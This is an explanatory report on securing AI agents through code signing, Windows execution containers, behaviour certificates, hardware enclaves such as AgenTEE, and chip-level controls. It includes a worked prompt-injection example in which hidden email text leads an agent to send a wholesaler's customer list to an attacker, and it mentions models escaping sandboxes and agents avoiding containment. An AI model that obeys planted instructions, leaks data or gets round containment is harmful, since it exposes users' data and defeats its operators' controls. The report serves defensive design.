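Microsoft's clearest use of signatures is for an agent's tools. Each Windows PC has a registry where agents can find MCP servers. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), the registry by default lists only servers that are properly packaged and signed, declare the capabilities they need and can run under containment. Developers can relax these checks for testing, and administrators can set looser rules for groups such as programmers. Microsoft announced the registry's connectors as a preview. An agent can also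 bypass the registry by starting an MCP server itself.

The agent workspace is a Windows session in which an agent has a separate account and its own desktop. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the PC.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains which files an agent in a workspace can open. In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later preview versions ask for consent, and the user can set each agent to "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". The setting covers all six folders together, so a user who always allows an agent access so that it can sort photos also lets it open any tax returns in Documents.

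The same page lists six principles of its own, which cover containment, activity logs, human supervision and limited privileges but do not mention signing. It also says that stricter rules for agent accounts will come in later releases. In October 2026, IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* still described agent workspaces as experimental.

The table shows how far Windows enforces each principle. It includes Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a newer system for limiting what an agent's tasks can access.

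| Principle | Where Windows enforces it | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | In agent workspaces and in one type of MXC container | Agents that run as ordinary programs under the user's account |
| Limited privileges | In agent workspaces and MXC containers | Agents, or parts of agents, that run outside both |
| Trusted signature | In the default rules for the registry of MCP servers | Agents themselves, unless an application control policy requires a signature |
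| Privacy | Partly, through file permissions | What an agent does with data it may read |

Signing the agent's own program therefore remains a principle rather than a default requirement. Windows still starts an unsigned agent unless App Control, Smart App Control or a similar rule blocks it.

### Signing the model, the skills and the permissions

A signature on the agent's program would not cover its model, skills, MCP servers or the text it reads during a task, so developers and researchers have tried to extend signing to some of these.

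NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue because, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a single compromised model can influence later decisions and access external systems. Users can check the signature to confirm that nobody has replaced the weights or edited a configuration file since NVIDIA signed the model.

The model signature does not verify how the model behaves. If the original model tends to obey instructions it finds in emails, a perfect copy will do the same. Similarly, signing a skill would expose tampering on a download site but not a harmful new version from the skill's own author.

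*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious control, "behaviour certificates" that list the tools, files and other resources an agent may use. An agent's developer can issue the certificate, or a company can inspect the agent and sign its own. The paper's contributors work at companies including Amazon's AWS, Google, Meta and Salesforce.

The certificate loads with the agent, and a software module checks the agent's actions against it. For example, the certificate could let an agent read certain files but write none, or run only approved commands. This is more useful than another proof of origin because the module checks each action when the agent attempts it, including actions nobody foresaw when the developer signed the program.

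But the A2AS controls work inside the agent's own software, so they constrain only agents whose developers or operators have installed them. Neelou and colleagues also warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security. A developer could issue a valid certificate that permits almost everything, so companies have good reason to write their own certificates. The paper presents a design without test results and leaves research on the certificate's format for later.

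### Valid signatures and a malicious email

Suppose a wholesaler with 4,000 customers uses an agent to answer enquiries by email. The publisher has signed the program, and the model, the skill and the MCP servers for email and customer records all have valid signatures too. The company has also signed a behaviour certificate that allows the agent to read mail, search customer records and send replies. The attack resembles one that Neelou and colleagues describe:

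1. An attacker sends an ordinary question about delivery times. Below it, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to collect the full customer list and send it to an outside address.
2. An employee asks the agent to answer the morning's mail.
3. The agent retrieves the message and passes its text, including the hidden part, to the model.
4. The model treats the hidden instruction as part of its task and requests the customer list.
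5. The agent emails the list to the attacker.

Every signature is still valid after the theft. The table shows what each one established and why the attack got past it.

| Part | What the signature or certificate establishes | Why it does not stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The publisher released this code | The code correctly carries out the model's tool calls |
| Model | The files match those the publisher signed | An exact copy can follow a hidden instruction |
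| Skill | The author wrote these instructions | The email adds another instruction without changing the skill |
| MCP servers | The publishers released these tools | The tools receive properly formed requests |
| Behaviour certificate | The company permits these types of action | The agent may search records and send mail |

The attack is possible because a language model receives trusted instructions and outside text together, with no firm boundary between them. When Microsoft introduced Copilot Actions, it warned that malicious content in a document or on the screen could lead an agent to send out data or install malware.

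Signing the email would not help, because the attacker can sign his own message. A2AS also includes "authenticated prompts", which attach a hash to each input so the agent can detect later changes, but here the hash would only show that the attacker's email had not been changed before it reached the model.

A narrower certificate would reduce the damage. If it let the agent open only one customer's record for each incoming email, the attacker would need at least 4,000 successful emails to get the whole list. If it let the agent send mail only within the company, the attack would fail, but the agent could no longer answer customers. Neelou and colleagues suggest human review of messages to outside addresses. Here someone would have to review every reply, which would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

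A2AS also puts tags around outside text and tells the model to distrust instructions inside them. The model might then ignore the hidden text and answer the question about delivery. But this defence depends on the model's judgement, whereas a limit outside the model still applies after the model has been fooled. By the paper's own account, models interpret rules like this one differently, and small models may not reason well enough to follow them.

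### How Microsoft Execution Containers work

Microsoft introduced Execution Containers in June with *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) and made them generally available on October 7. A container is a restricted environment in which an agent runs a task, such as a command its model has just written. The developer specifies which resources the task may use, and Windows enforces those limits. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, the agent cannot change its own rights.

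MXC offers four types of container on Windows:

- A process container restricts the files and network connections available to a task within the user's environment. It is light and fast, which suits coding agents.
- A session container gives the agent a separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard, so it can work for a long time alongside the user.
- A WSL container runs Linux tools on a Windows PC.
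- A microVM uses the processor's virtualization features to separate risky work more strongly. This type is still experimental.

According to an analysis by Origin, a container request in the preview version consisted of a command and a policy. The policy specified which folders the command could only read, which it could also write to, and which it could not open, as well as its access to the network and the user interface.

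Companies can set an upper limit on these requests through Intune. Microsoft calls the limit a ceiling. The administrator marks folders as denied, read-only or read-write, chooses what network access to allow, and applies the policy to one supported agent or to all of them. The process then works as follows:

1. The agent asks Windows for a container with certain permissions.
2. Windows compares the request with the ceiling.
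3. If the request stays within the ceiling, Windows grants it and the task runs with the permissions requested.
4. If any part exceeds the ceiling, Windows denies the request and returns enough information for the agent to ask for less.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that can work in a project's folder but cannot open a folder of credentials. Suppose the administrator also makes a folder of technical manuals read-only and allows network connections only within the PC. The table shows how Windows would handle four requests.

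| What the agent requests | Windows' answer | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write the project folder | Granted | Start the task |
| Read the project and credentials folders | Denied | Ask again without the credentials folder |
| Read the project folder and write to the manuals folder | Denied | Ask to read the manuals only |
| Read and write the project folder, with internet access | Denied | Ask again without internet access |

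Suppose a coding agent opens a project file containing a hidden instruction to copy passwords from the credentials folder. The model may write a command to do so, but if the command runs in the container, Windows blocks it whether or not the model detects the trick. Neither a signature nor a warning in the prompt offers that protection.

The same container would not stop the agent from following a hidden instruction to add a security hole to the project's code, because the agent needs write access to that code. If the administrator allowed internet access so that the agent could download packages, the agent might also be able to upload the code. The wholesaler's customer list would be at risk even with MXC, because the agent has legitimate access to both the customer records and the mail service. IlSoftware.it notes that data an agent may legitimately access still needs finer permissions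 and controls on communication.

Permissions that are too tight can stop an agent from finishing its work. MXC therefore has a learning mode, which blocks and records forbidden actions, and a permissive mode, which records them but allows them. Permissive mode is useful for finding out what an agent needs, much like audit mode in App Control. It should not remain on afterwards, because it does not enforce the container's limits.

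### How much isolation to expect

During the preview, Microsoft warned developers that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Some generated policies were too permissive, and Microsoft promised to correct them before wider release. The October release is a sign of progress, but the four container types still differ in strength.

In its June announcement, Microsoft cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping restricted environments, and presents the microVM as a stronger barrier for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code. A company trying an agent from an unknown maker has the most reason to use a microVM, but it is the only one of the four types that is still experimental.

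At first, the Intune ceiling applies only to process containers. It covers MXC-enabled agents that Microsoft's security software can identify, beginning with the command-line coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex CLI. Intune's wider system for governing agents was still in preview in November, according to Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*.

### Agents that never request a container

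The ceiling can restrict only an agent that requests a container. If an employee runs a home-made Python agent that doesn't request one, Windows has nothing to compare with the ceiling. The script runs with the employee's usual rights, so it can open the credentials folder if the employee can. A malicious agent has a strong incentive to avoid MXC so that it also runs without the ceiling's limits.

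MXC is a set of components that developers build into their software, so users cannot switch it on for every agent. In October, Microsoft said OpenClaw, Replit and several other products already supported it, and that Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity would follow. A product that supports MXC may still run some tasks outside a container. In the GitHub Copilot app, for instance, a user can turn on "Sandbox new sessions" in a project's settings. If the option is off, the containment an administrator expects may be missing.

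Microsoft said in June that companies could use Intune to require isolation. The policy it described in November only sets the maximum permissions for MXC-enabled agents and does not require other programs to run in containers.

Application control can close part of this gap. An administrator could allow Copilot CLI and Codex CLI, set a ceiling for both, and block every other agent. On a receptionist's PC with no general-purpose interpreter, this should work well against agents that come as ordinary programs. An unapproved agent could not start, and the ceiling would apply whenever an approved agent requested a container.

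The administrator would still have to check that the approved agents use containers for all important work. An allowlist entry confirms a program's identity but not its sandbox settings, and an update from the same publisher could change which tasks the agent isolates. A simple test is to place a harmless file outside the project folder, where the policy should block access, and ask the agent to open it. If the agent succeeds, the task is not properly contained.

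The gap remains on a programmer's PC because an approved interpreter can run an unapproved agent, which is also why OpenClaw is hard to block. To close it, Windows would need a rule that lets an interpreter start only inside a container, whatever script it runs. Programmers would then have to arrange permissions for their ordinary scripts too, and many would probably ask for exemptions.

A company can run an agent that does not support MXC on a separate computer, without the cooperation of the agent's maker. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents runs agents on a cloud PC that the company manages and can discard if an attacker compromises it. The agent then has no direct access to files on the employee's laptop. But if the company gives the agent a mailbox and access to customer records, the hidden instruction in the wholesaler's email could still work.

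## AgenTEE: running an agent inside protected hardware on an edge device

A Windows container limits what an agent can reach, but Windows, and anyone who has taken control of it, can still read the agent's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the agent by preventing the operating system from accessing its memory. AgenTEE, a research system from Imperial College London, uses this protection for agents on edge devices, which are phones, vehicles, factory computers and other machines that process data locally instead of sending it to a data centre.

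### What a TEE adds to a signature check

A signature check confirms that an agent's program is intact when it starts. If malware later takes over the operating system, it can read the agent's passwords or change the agent's instructions in memory, even though the signature on the file remains valid. A TEE protects the code and data while the program runs.

A company that licenses an expensive model can't rely on a phone's own signature check, because whoever controls the phone could switch the check off and report that it had passed. Protected hardware can instead produce an attestation report for the company, signed with a key that the operating system cannot use.

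*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) gives the standard names for the roles. The attester is the TEE being examined, the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to send the model. One company can be both verifier and relying party.

### Attestation with three components

The device summarises the software it has loaded in a single running value, called a measurement. It hashes each component before that component runs, and updates the value:

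new value = hash of (old value joined with the component's hash)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers. Joining two numbers means writing them side by side, and hashing the result means dividing it by 97 and keeping the remainder. The value starts at 00, and the device loads firmware with the hash 12, an operating system with the hash 47 and an agent with the hash 85. In the last column, somebody has changed one file in the operating system, so the operating system's hash is 48.

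| Component loaded | Original software | One changed file |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0012 gives 12 | 0012 gives 12 |
| Operating system | 1247 gives 83 | 1248 gives 84 |
| Agent | 8385 gives 43 | 8485 gives 46 |

The verifier receives 46 instead of the expected 43, even though the agent is unchanged. The result also depends on loading order, so loading the agent before the operating system would give 22.

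The final value doesn't identify which file changed. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for older Arm hardware, therefore also keeps a log of the individual measurements, which a verifier can check against the protected value.

Software can add to the running value but cannot reset it. In this toy version, an attacker could still swap the agent for a file with the hash 82, which would bring the value back to 43. With a real hash function, finding such a file is not feasible.

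The device and the relying party then go through these steps:

1. The relying party sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The device's trusted hardware and firmware put the challenge and the measurement into a report and sign it.
3. The verifier follows the certificate chain from the signing key to the chip maker, which shows that a genuine chip produced the report.
4. It looks for the challenge in the report. *virtCCA* (2023) uses the challenge in this way to ensure that the report is fresh, since otherwise an attacker could send an old one.
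5. It compares the measurement with the expected value.
6. If everything matches, the relying party sends the key, model or data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

The verifier needs the expected value in advance. Every software update changes that value, so somebody must maintain a list of acceptable values, much as an administrator maintains hash rules in an allowlist.

According to *Sharing is caring* (2026), Arm's newer design keeps an initial measurement of the code, data and configuration present at launch, as well as extensible measurements that can record what the software loads afterwards.

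### Companies that distrust one another on one phone

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, consider an agent that several companies have built together. One wrote the agent, another trained the model, and others supply apps such as banking or travel booking. They all have something to hide:

- The agent's maker wants to protect its code and its system prompt, the standing instructions to the model. Earlier research cited in the paper found that even a partial leak makes prompt injection easier.
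- The model's maker wants to protect the weights, along with the data the model stores about the conversation in progress. An attacker who could read that data might reconstruct the prompts, and one who could change it might steer the model.
- The app makers have passwords, access keys and business logic.

AgenTEE's threat model assumes that each company and the phone's operating system may try to obtain the others' secrets. It also assumes that users trust their own phones and that everybody trusts the processor and its firmware. The model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through differences in timing.

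Many phones already have a TEE called Arm TrustZone, but it mainly runs small services from the device's vendor, such as copy protection for video. It has limited memory and is hard for outside developers to use. AgenTEE relies on the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), TrustZone's successor for general software.

CCA runs software in protected virtual machines called realms. The phone's hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, still assigns memory and processor time to each realm, but the hardware stops it from reading the realm's memory. Trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor checks the hypervisor's requests. The monitor has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 in the hypervisor, so there are fewer places for a bug that could expose a secret.

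### How AgenTEE separates and connects the parts

AgenTEE gives the agent, the model and the third-party apps separate realms. They start as follows:

1. Each company has the phone load a publicly available software image into its realm.
2. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the company and sends an attestation report.
3. The company checks the report and sends its secrets, such as the model weights, the prompts or the agent's code.
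4. The companies also check the reports of the realms that theirs will work with.
5. The realms set up shared memory for their messages.
6. The agent signals that it is ready, and an ordinary app on the phone passes the user's requests to it.

Realms can normally exchange data only through memory that the hypervisor can read, so they have to encrypt every message. AgenTEE avoids this with a method from *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025), in which the firmware lets two realms share protected memory. In the paper's tests, this took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than exchanging encrypted messages. The method added 1,825 lines to the firmware, or about 6%.

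Both realms must agree to share memory, and each must name the other. The firmware gives every new realm a fresh identifier and includes it in the attestation report, so a company can link the identifier to the code it has checked. A realm's memory address would be unsafe as an identifier, because a malicious hypervisor could shut down an approved realm and start a hostile one at the same address.

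The order of the start-up steps limits what the companies can learn about each other. The initial measurement covers only the public image, because the agent's private code and prompts arrive later. Unless the image adds them to the extensible measurements, the bank can confirm which loader is running in the agent's realm but not which agent it has loaded.

### What the tests measured

No commercial device had CCA when Abdollahi and colleagues built AgenTEE, so they used a Radxa Rock 5B, an inexpensive single-board computer. They ran it with *OpenCCA* (2025), a research framework that emulates CCA on older Arm hardware for evaluating performance. In September 2026, Sakurai still had to use an emulator because no production hardware was available. Tests on emulated CCA can estimate how much CCA would slow an agent down, but they can't show that a real chip's isolation would withstand an attack.

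The researchers wrote two agents, a chatbot and a travel planner, and ran each with two small models, GPT2-Medium and Llama-3.2-1B. They compared AgenTEE with two less protected setups, one running the agent and the model as ordinary processes and the other running them in ordinary virtual machines. The table gives the median time for a complete query, over nine queries.

| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | Increase over processes |
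|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT2-Medium | 93.45 s | 96.29 s | 98.25 s | 5.14% |
| Chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B | 277.80 s | 284.90 s | 289.55 s | 4.23% |
| Travel planner, GPT2-Medium | 163.82 s | 168.99 s | 170.77 s | 4.24% |
| Travel planner, Llama-3.2-1B | 462.31 s | 473.26 s | 485.18 s | 4.95% |

The paper lists an overhead of 4.08% for the last row, but the times it reports give 4.95%. Both figures are consistent with its headline claim of less than 5.15% overhead.

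That headline result is for complete queries. For the chatbot with GPT2-Medium, inference alone (running the model) took 6.57% longer. The increase for the complete query was smaller because the ordinary processes spent about 1.3 seconds outside the model, while AgenTEE spent almost none.

Much of the slowdown comes from virtualization itself. In the same test, switching from processes to ordinary virtual machines added 2.84 seconds, and switching from ordinary virtual machines to realms added another 1.96 seconds.

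The measurements cover only the exchange between the agent and the model, not third-party apps or the time needed to start and attest the realms. The queries took one and a half to eight minutes, far too long for most people to wait. Abdollahi and colleagues expect modern phones to be much faster, and a planned extension to CCA will let realms use graphics and AI accelerators. The overhead will then need to be measured again, because a delay that is negligible in a five-minute query could be significant if the query takes only five seconds.

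The tests are good evidence that isolation need not make a small local model much slower. The researchers mounted no attacks on AgenTEE, so the tests do not show how secure it is.

### A correctly loaded agent that someone misleads

An agent that has passed attestation can still obey a hidden instruction in a web page, as the wholesaler's agent obeyed one in an email. Its measurements don't change, because they cover the software the device loaded, not the text the agent read. The protected memory also hides the instruction from any security software in the phone's operating system.

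Three of AgenTEE's researchers acknowledge this limit in a separate survey, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), where they write that a TEE will "faithfully execute" the behaviour of a badly specified or misaligned agent. A model poisoned during training also attests correctly, and a tool that returns harmful instructions can too.

Delegation makes the problem worse. If one agent passes part of its task to a second, attestation can identify the code of both, but the second agent receives the user's wishes in ordinary language, and the first may have misunderstood or altered them. Forough and colleagues know of no standard way to prove that the final action stayed within what the user authorised.

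AgenTEE's separate realms reduce the damage a misled agent can do. The agent can't read the model's weights or the bank app's access keys, because those are in other realms. It can still ask the bank app to do anything the app allows.

Malware can also mislead the agent without prompt injection. The user types requests into an ordinary app, outside the realms, so malware that controls the phone's operating system could change a payment of €20 to €2,000 before the request reaches the agent. AgenTEE excludes this case by assuming that users can trust their phones.

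### Withholding secrets does not stop a program from running

Attestation lets companies shut out unapproved agents. The model's maker can send the model's decryption key only to approved images, and a bank can open its service only to approved agents.

But the unapproved agent can still run on the phone as an ordinary app, with a different model. If the user grants it access, it can read messages and upload photos without requesting anything that requires attestation. Another control, such as mandatory signing or an allowlist, is needed to stop it from running.

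CCA does not reserve its protected area for approved software. *Aster* (2024), a design for using CCA on Android, points out that the hypervisor can launch arbitrary virtual machines as realms. An unvetted agent could therefore run in a realm, and the hardware would sign an accurate report of the realm's contents. The report would not match any value on a relying party's list, so the agent would get no secrets, but it would still be running in protected memory. Aster adds checks on the device, which the firmware performs because the design treats Android as untrusted.

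### What the device's owner cannot see

The isolation that hides a model from malware also hides an agent from the phone's owner. The owner can't read the agent's prompt or inspect its memory, and a monitoring tool that recognises agents by the command shells they start would not detect one inside a realm. The owner's system can still shut the realm down, because the hypervisor controls processor time and memory, but the owner would have to decide whether to do so with little idea of what the agent was doing.

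The protection that keeps the operating system out of a realm can also hide a rootkit installed by an attacker who breaks in over the network. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an inspection tool that runs in the firmware and can read a realm's memory from outside. On a simulator, it detected Diamorphine, a real rootkit, hiding processes and tampering with the table that Linux uses to handle requests from programs. The tool can schedule its own inspections, so a hostile hypervisor can't warn the rootkit to clean up first.

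RealmEye sends its results, encrypted, to the realm's owner. In AgenTEE, that would be the company that supplied the agent, not the phone's owner. Giving the phone's owner the same results would expose the secrets that the companies chose a TEE to protect. As a compromise, an independent auditor could examine the private code and publish its measurement. The phone's owner could then confirm, without seeing the code, that the audited version was running, as long as the measurement covered everything the company sent after launch.

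### Cheap physical attacks on server TEEs

In 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the computer.

| Attack | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Less than $50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel servers, and falsified attestation on AMD servers |
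| WireTap | About $1,000 | Exposed protected data on Intel servers, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with newer DDR5 memory, and other secret keys from AMD servers |

The cost figures for the first two come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The servers encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values and work out some of them. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory.

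Stolen attestation keys do the most harm because their effect extends beyond one machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, used a key from TEE.fail to sign false reports for software running without TEE protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips by presenting evidence from a different computer. A relying party that accepts such a report sends its secrets to the attacker.

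An attacker needs physical access, and TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). In a data centre, few people have both. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says an attacker might reach a server through routes such as maintenance staff or government surveillance. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

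Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, though it said an optional memory setting on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

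The replies are consistent with the companies' earlier documents. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many customers use server TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption of existing processors with an update.

Customers have therefore begun to ask where a machine is as well as what it runs. In TEE Anchor, the organisation that guards a server signs a certificate for the unique number of the server's processor, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. Sakurai's prototype added only about 5 milliseconds to the check. This approach makes sense for a locked data centre, but much less for a delivery van, which may be parked on the street overnight even if a reputable company owns it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

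Physical access is a more serious problem for AgenTEE than for a server, because the person most likely to want a copy of a phone's model may be the phone's user, who has the phone all day and can take it apart in private. AgenTEE's threat model excludes this kind of physical attack.

The 2025 attacks targeted servers with removable memory modules. Phone makers usually solder memory in place, which makes it harder to insert an interposer, so the attacks don't prove that a CCA phone would be vulnerable. Qu and colleagues rely on CCA's memory encryption to stop physical attacks, but that is weak reassurance because the attacked Intel and AMD servers encrypted their memory too.

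Some attacks on attestation do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors.

### Releasing secrets to devices in the field

Microsoft's September 2026 guidance, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, recommends two checks before a device receives weights, keys or data. Attestation shows whether the system about to run the software is acceptable. Provenance, a record of where each component came from and how it was built, shows whether to trust the model, the agent's definition and the documents the agent will search. An organisation needs both checks because either the system or the model can be compromised while the other is sound.

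Microsoft treats the release of secrets as a lease that the device must renew with fresh evidence. Suppose a water company runs an agent at a remote pumping station and renews the agent's access to the control system every eight hours. If somebody alters the agent's software an hour after a renewal, the altered version could keep that access for seven more hours. A one-hour lease would cut this to less than an hour, but the station would lose control of its pumps if its internet connection failed for an afternoon.

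Disconnected devices cannot receive revocations or new rules. Microsoft says these devices must be able to verify software and enforce policy locally, and should postpone risky operations if the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence.

A lease works well for controlling access to a service, because the service can reject an expired credential. It is less useful for protecting model weights, since someone who has copied the decrypted weights keeps them after the lease ends.

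Microsoft also tells organisations to assume that prompt injection will happen. It recommends a mediator, a component outside the model that applies fixed rules to every action the model proposes. At the pumping station, the mediator could let the agent set the pumps to between 40% and 60% of capacity, no more than twice an hour, and release the control system's credential only for those commands. A misled agent could still choose 60% at a bad moment, but it could not run the pumps at full power. Microsoft also calls for independent approval or a fail-safe mechanism for irreversible or high-consequence actions.

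AgenTEE has no such mediator, but one could run in its own realm between the agent and the apps. Attestation would then let the water company confirm that its rules were in force before releasing the credential. The mediator would also constrain an agent from an unknown maker, if the agent had no other way to reach the pumps.

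## Proposals for chips that run only authorized AI software

The protected hardware that AgenTEE relies on will run an unknown agent and sign an accurate report about it. Some researchers propose chips that would block unapproved software instead. Their proposals concern AI accelerators, the processors (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that train and run large models. If every accelerator rejected unapproved work, an agent's maker could no longer get around controls by renaming a file or switching interpreters, because no accelerator would run the model behind the agent.

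### Provably compliant hardware

The most demanding proposal comes from the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want chips to require a mathematical proof of what a program will do, not just a signature from someone who approved it. They define several terms:

- Proof-carrying code is software that can output, on demand, a formal proof that it meets a specification.
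- Provably compliant hardware is a device that provably meets a specification of its own. One of their examples is a GPU that refuses to run anything except proof-carrying code.
- A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a rule before it allows an action. A meta-contract controls how people may change such rules, for instance by voting.

The process would work roughly like this:

1. People write the specification, with help from AI.
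2. An AI system writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. The hardware runs a proof checker and refuses the program if any step of the proof fails.
4. The operating system remembers which proofs have passed, so it checks each program only once.

Finding a proof can mean searching an enormous number of candidates, but checking one is quick. An existing checker for the proof language Metamath is only 300 lines of Python. People would therefore need to understand only the specification and the checker, without having to understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote it.

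A proof that an agent meets its specification could rule out failures that signatures do not prevent. If the specification of the wholesaler's agent had forbidden sending a customer's data to anyone but that customer, and the proof had covered every possible input, the hidden instruction in the email could not have made the agent leak the customer list.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that, unlike today's AI agents, the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because these are too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods, and other tools would convert them into ordinary code. Alternatively, an unverified model could recommend actions if it supplied a safety proof for each one.

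### Why they reject anything less than proof

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that testing can reveal problems but can't show that none remain, and that training a model on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Even a careful company can't control what others do with a model they have downloaded. When Meta gave academics access to one of its models, the weights leaked within a week.

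"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, bases its central argument on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI might find.

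I think this argument establishes less than Tegmark and Omohundro need. A safe program has a proof in principle, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof does not mean the program is flawed. A proof also applies to a mathematical description of a chip, and the real chip may differ. A description of the processor alone could easily leave out a memory attack such as Battering RAM. Tegmark and Omohundro list formal models of hardware and tampering among the problems still to solve.

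Writing the specification may be harder still, because nobody knows how to express "don't harm humans" as a formula. Proponents reply that simpler rules would already be valuable, such as a rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. That is a good reason to start the research, but a chip that enforces only simple rules will still run harmful programs that comply with them.

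Writing verified programs has become much easier since 2023. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reports that AI produced formally verified code for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These software results don't yet provide provable protections for hardware. In a later comment, Omohundro argued that such protections would allow firm limits on how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself.

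### Licences that run out

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, a less ambitious design in which the chip checks for permission instead of proof. A cryptographic key unlocks the chip for a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key.

For example, a chip that performs a million billion operations a second would use up a licence for a billion trillion operations in about 11.6 days of continuous work. If somebody stole the chip after five days, the thief would get at most 6.6 more days of use at full speed.

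Revocation depends on a shutdown command reaching the chip, and the owner can block that command. With expiry, the chip stops without any message unless it receives a new licence, which the owner can't forge.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that some existing AI chips could support such licences within a year. The chips would need to verify their firmware, block older versions and have secure permanent memory. Physical attacks could still defeat the scheme, though they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

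The more elaborate design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can monitor all data and instructions going in and out. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The guarantee processor could enforce a rule such as a ban on unlicensed training runs above a set size. Each processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how many operations went into them. Other processors would add up these counts and block the run if the total exceeded the limit. To keep the rules current, the device could stop working unless its owner installed regular firmware updates, for instance every three months.

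### Tracking chips in 2026

US policy in 2026 has focused on where chips are, not which programs they run. In March, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act that did not require chip makers to add location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic data centre inspections could satisfy that version.

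In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software had been mostly voluntary and had not shared a chip's location by default, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

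Petrie and colleagues suggested that export controls could create demand for their design. Location checks are among its simpler uses, but they do not restrict which models or agents an operator can run on a chip in a permitted country.

### Signed code in a sealed data centre

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for accelerators to block unsigned code, but only in a few exceptionally secure rooms. It aims to enable AI companies to protect their most valuable models from the world's most capable spies by 2028 or 2029. That means withstanding an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

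The standard places model weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Enclaves block all software by default, and people may not write and run code there interactively. A control called SI-7(15) requires the accelerators to verify a signature on all code, including the operators that make up a workload. An operator is a single computing step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

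Checking each operator's signature separately isn't enough, because an attacker who controlled the host computer could combine approved operators to send out the weights. For example, one operator might copy a block of numbers and another might write data to an outgoing reply. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest that firmware accept operators only in an approved order, or that companies merge operators into larger blocks and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together.

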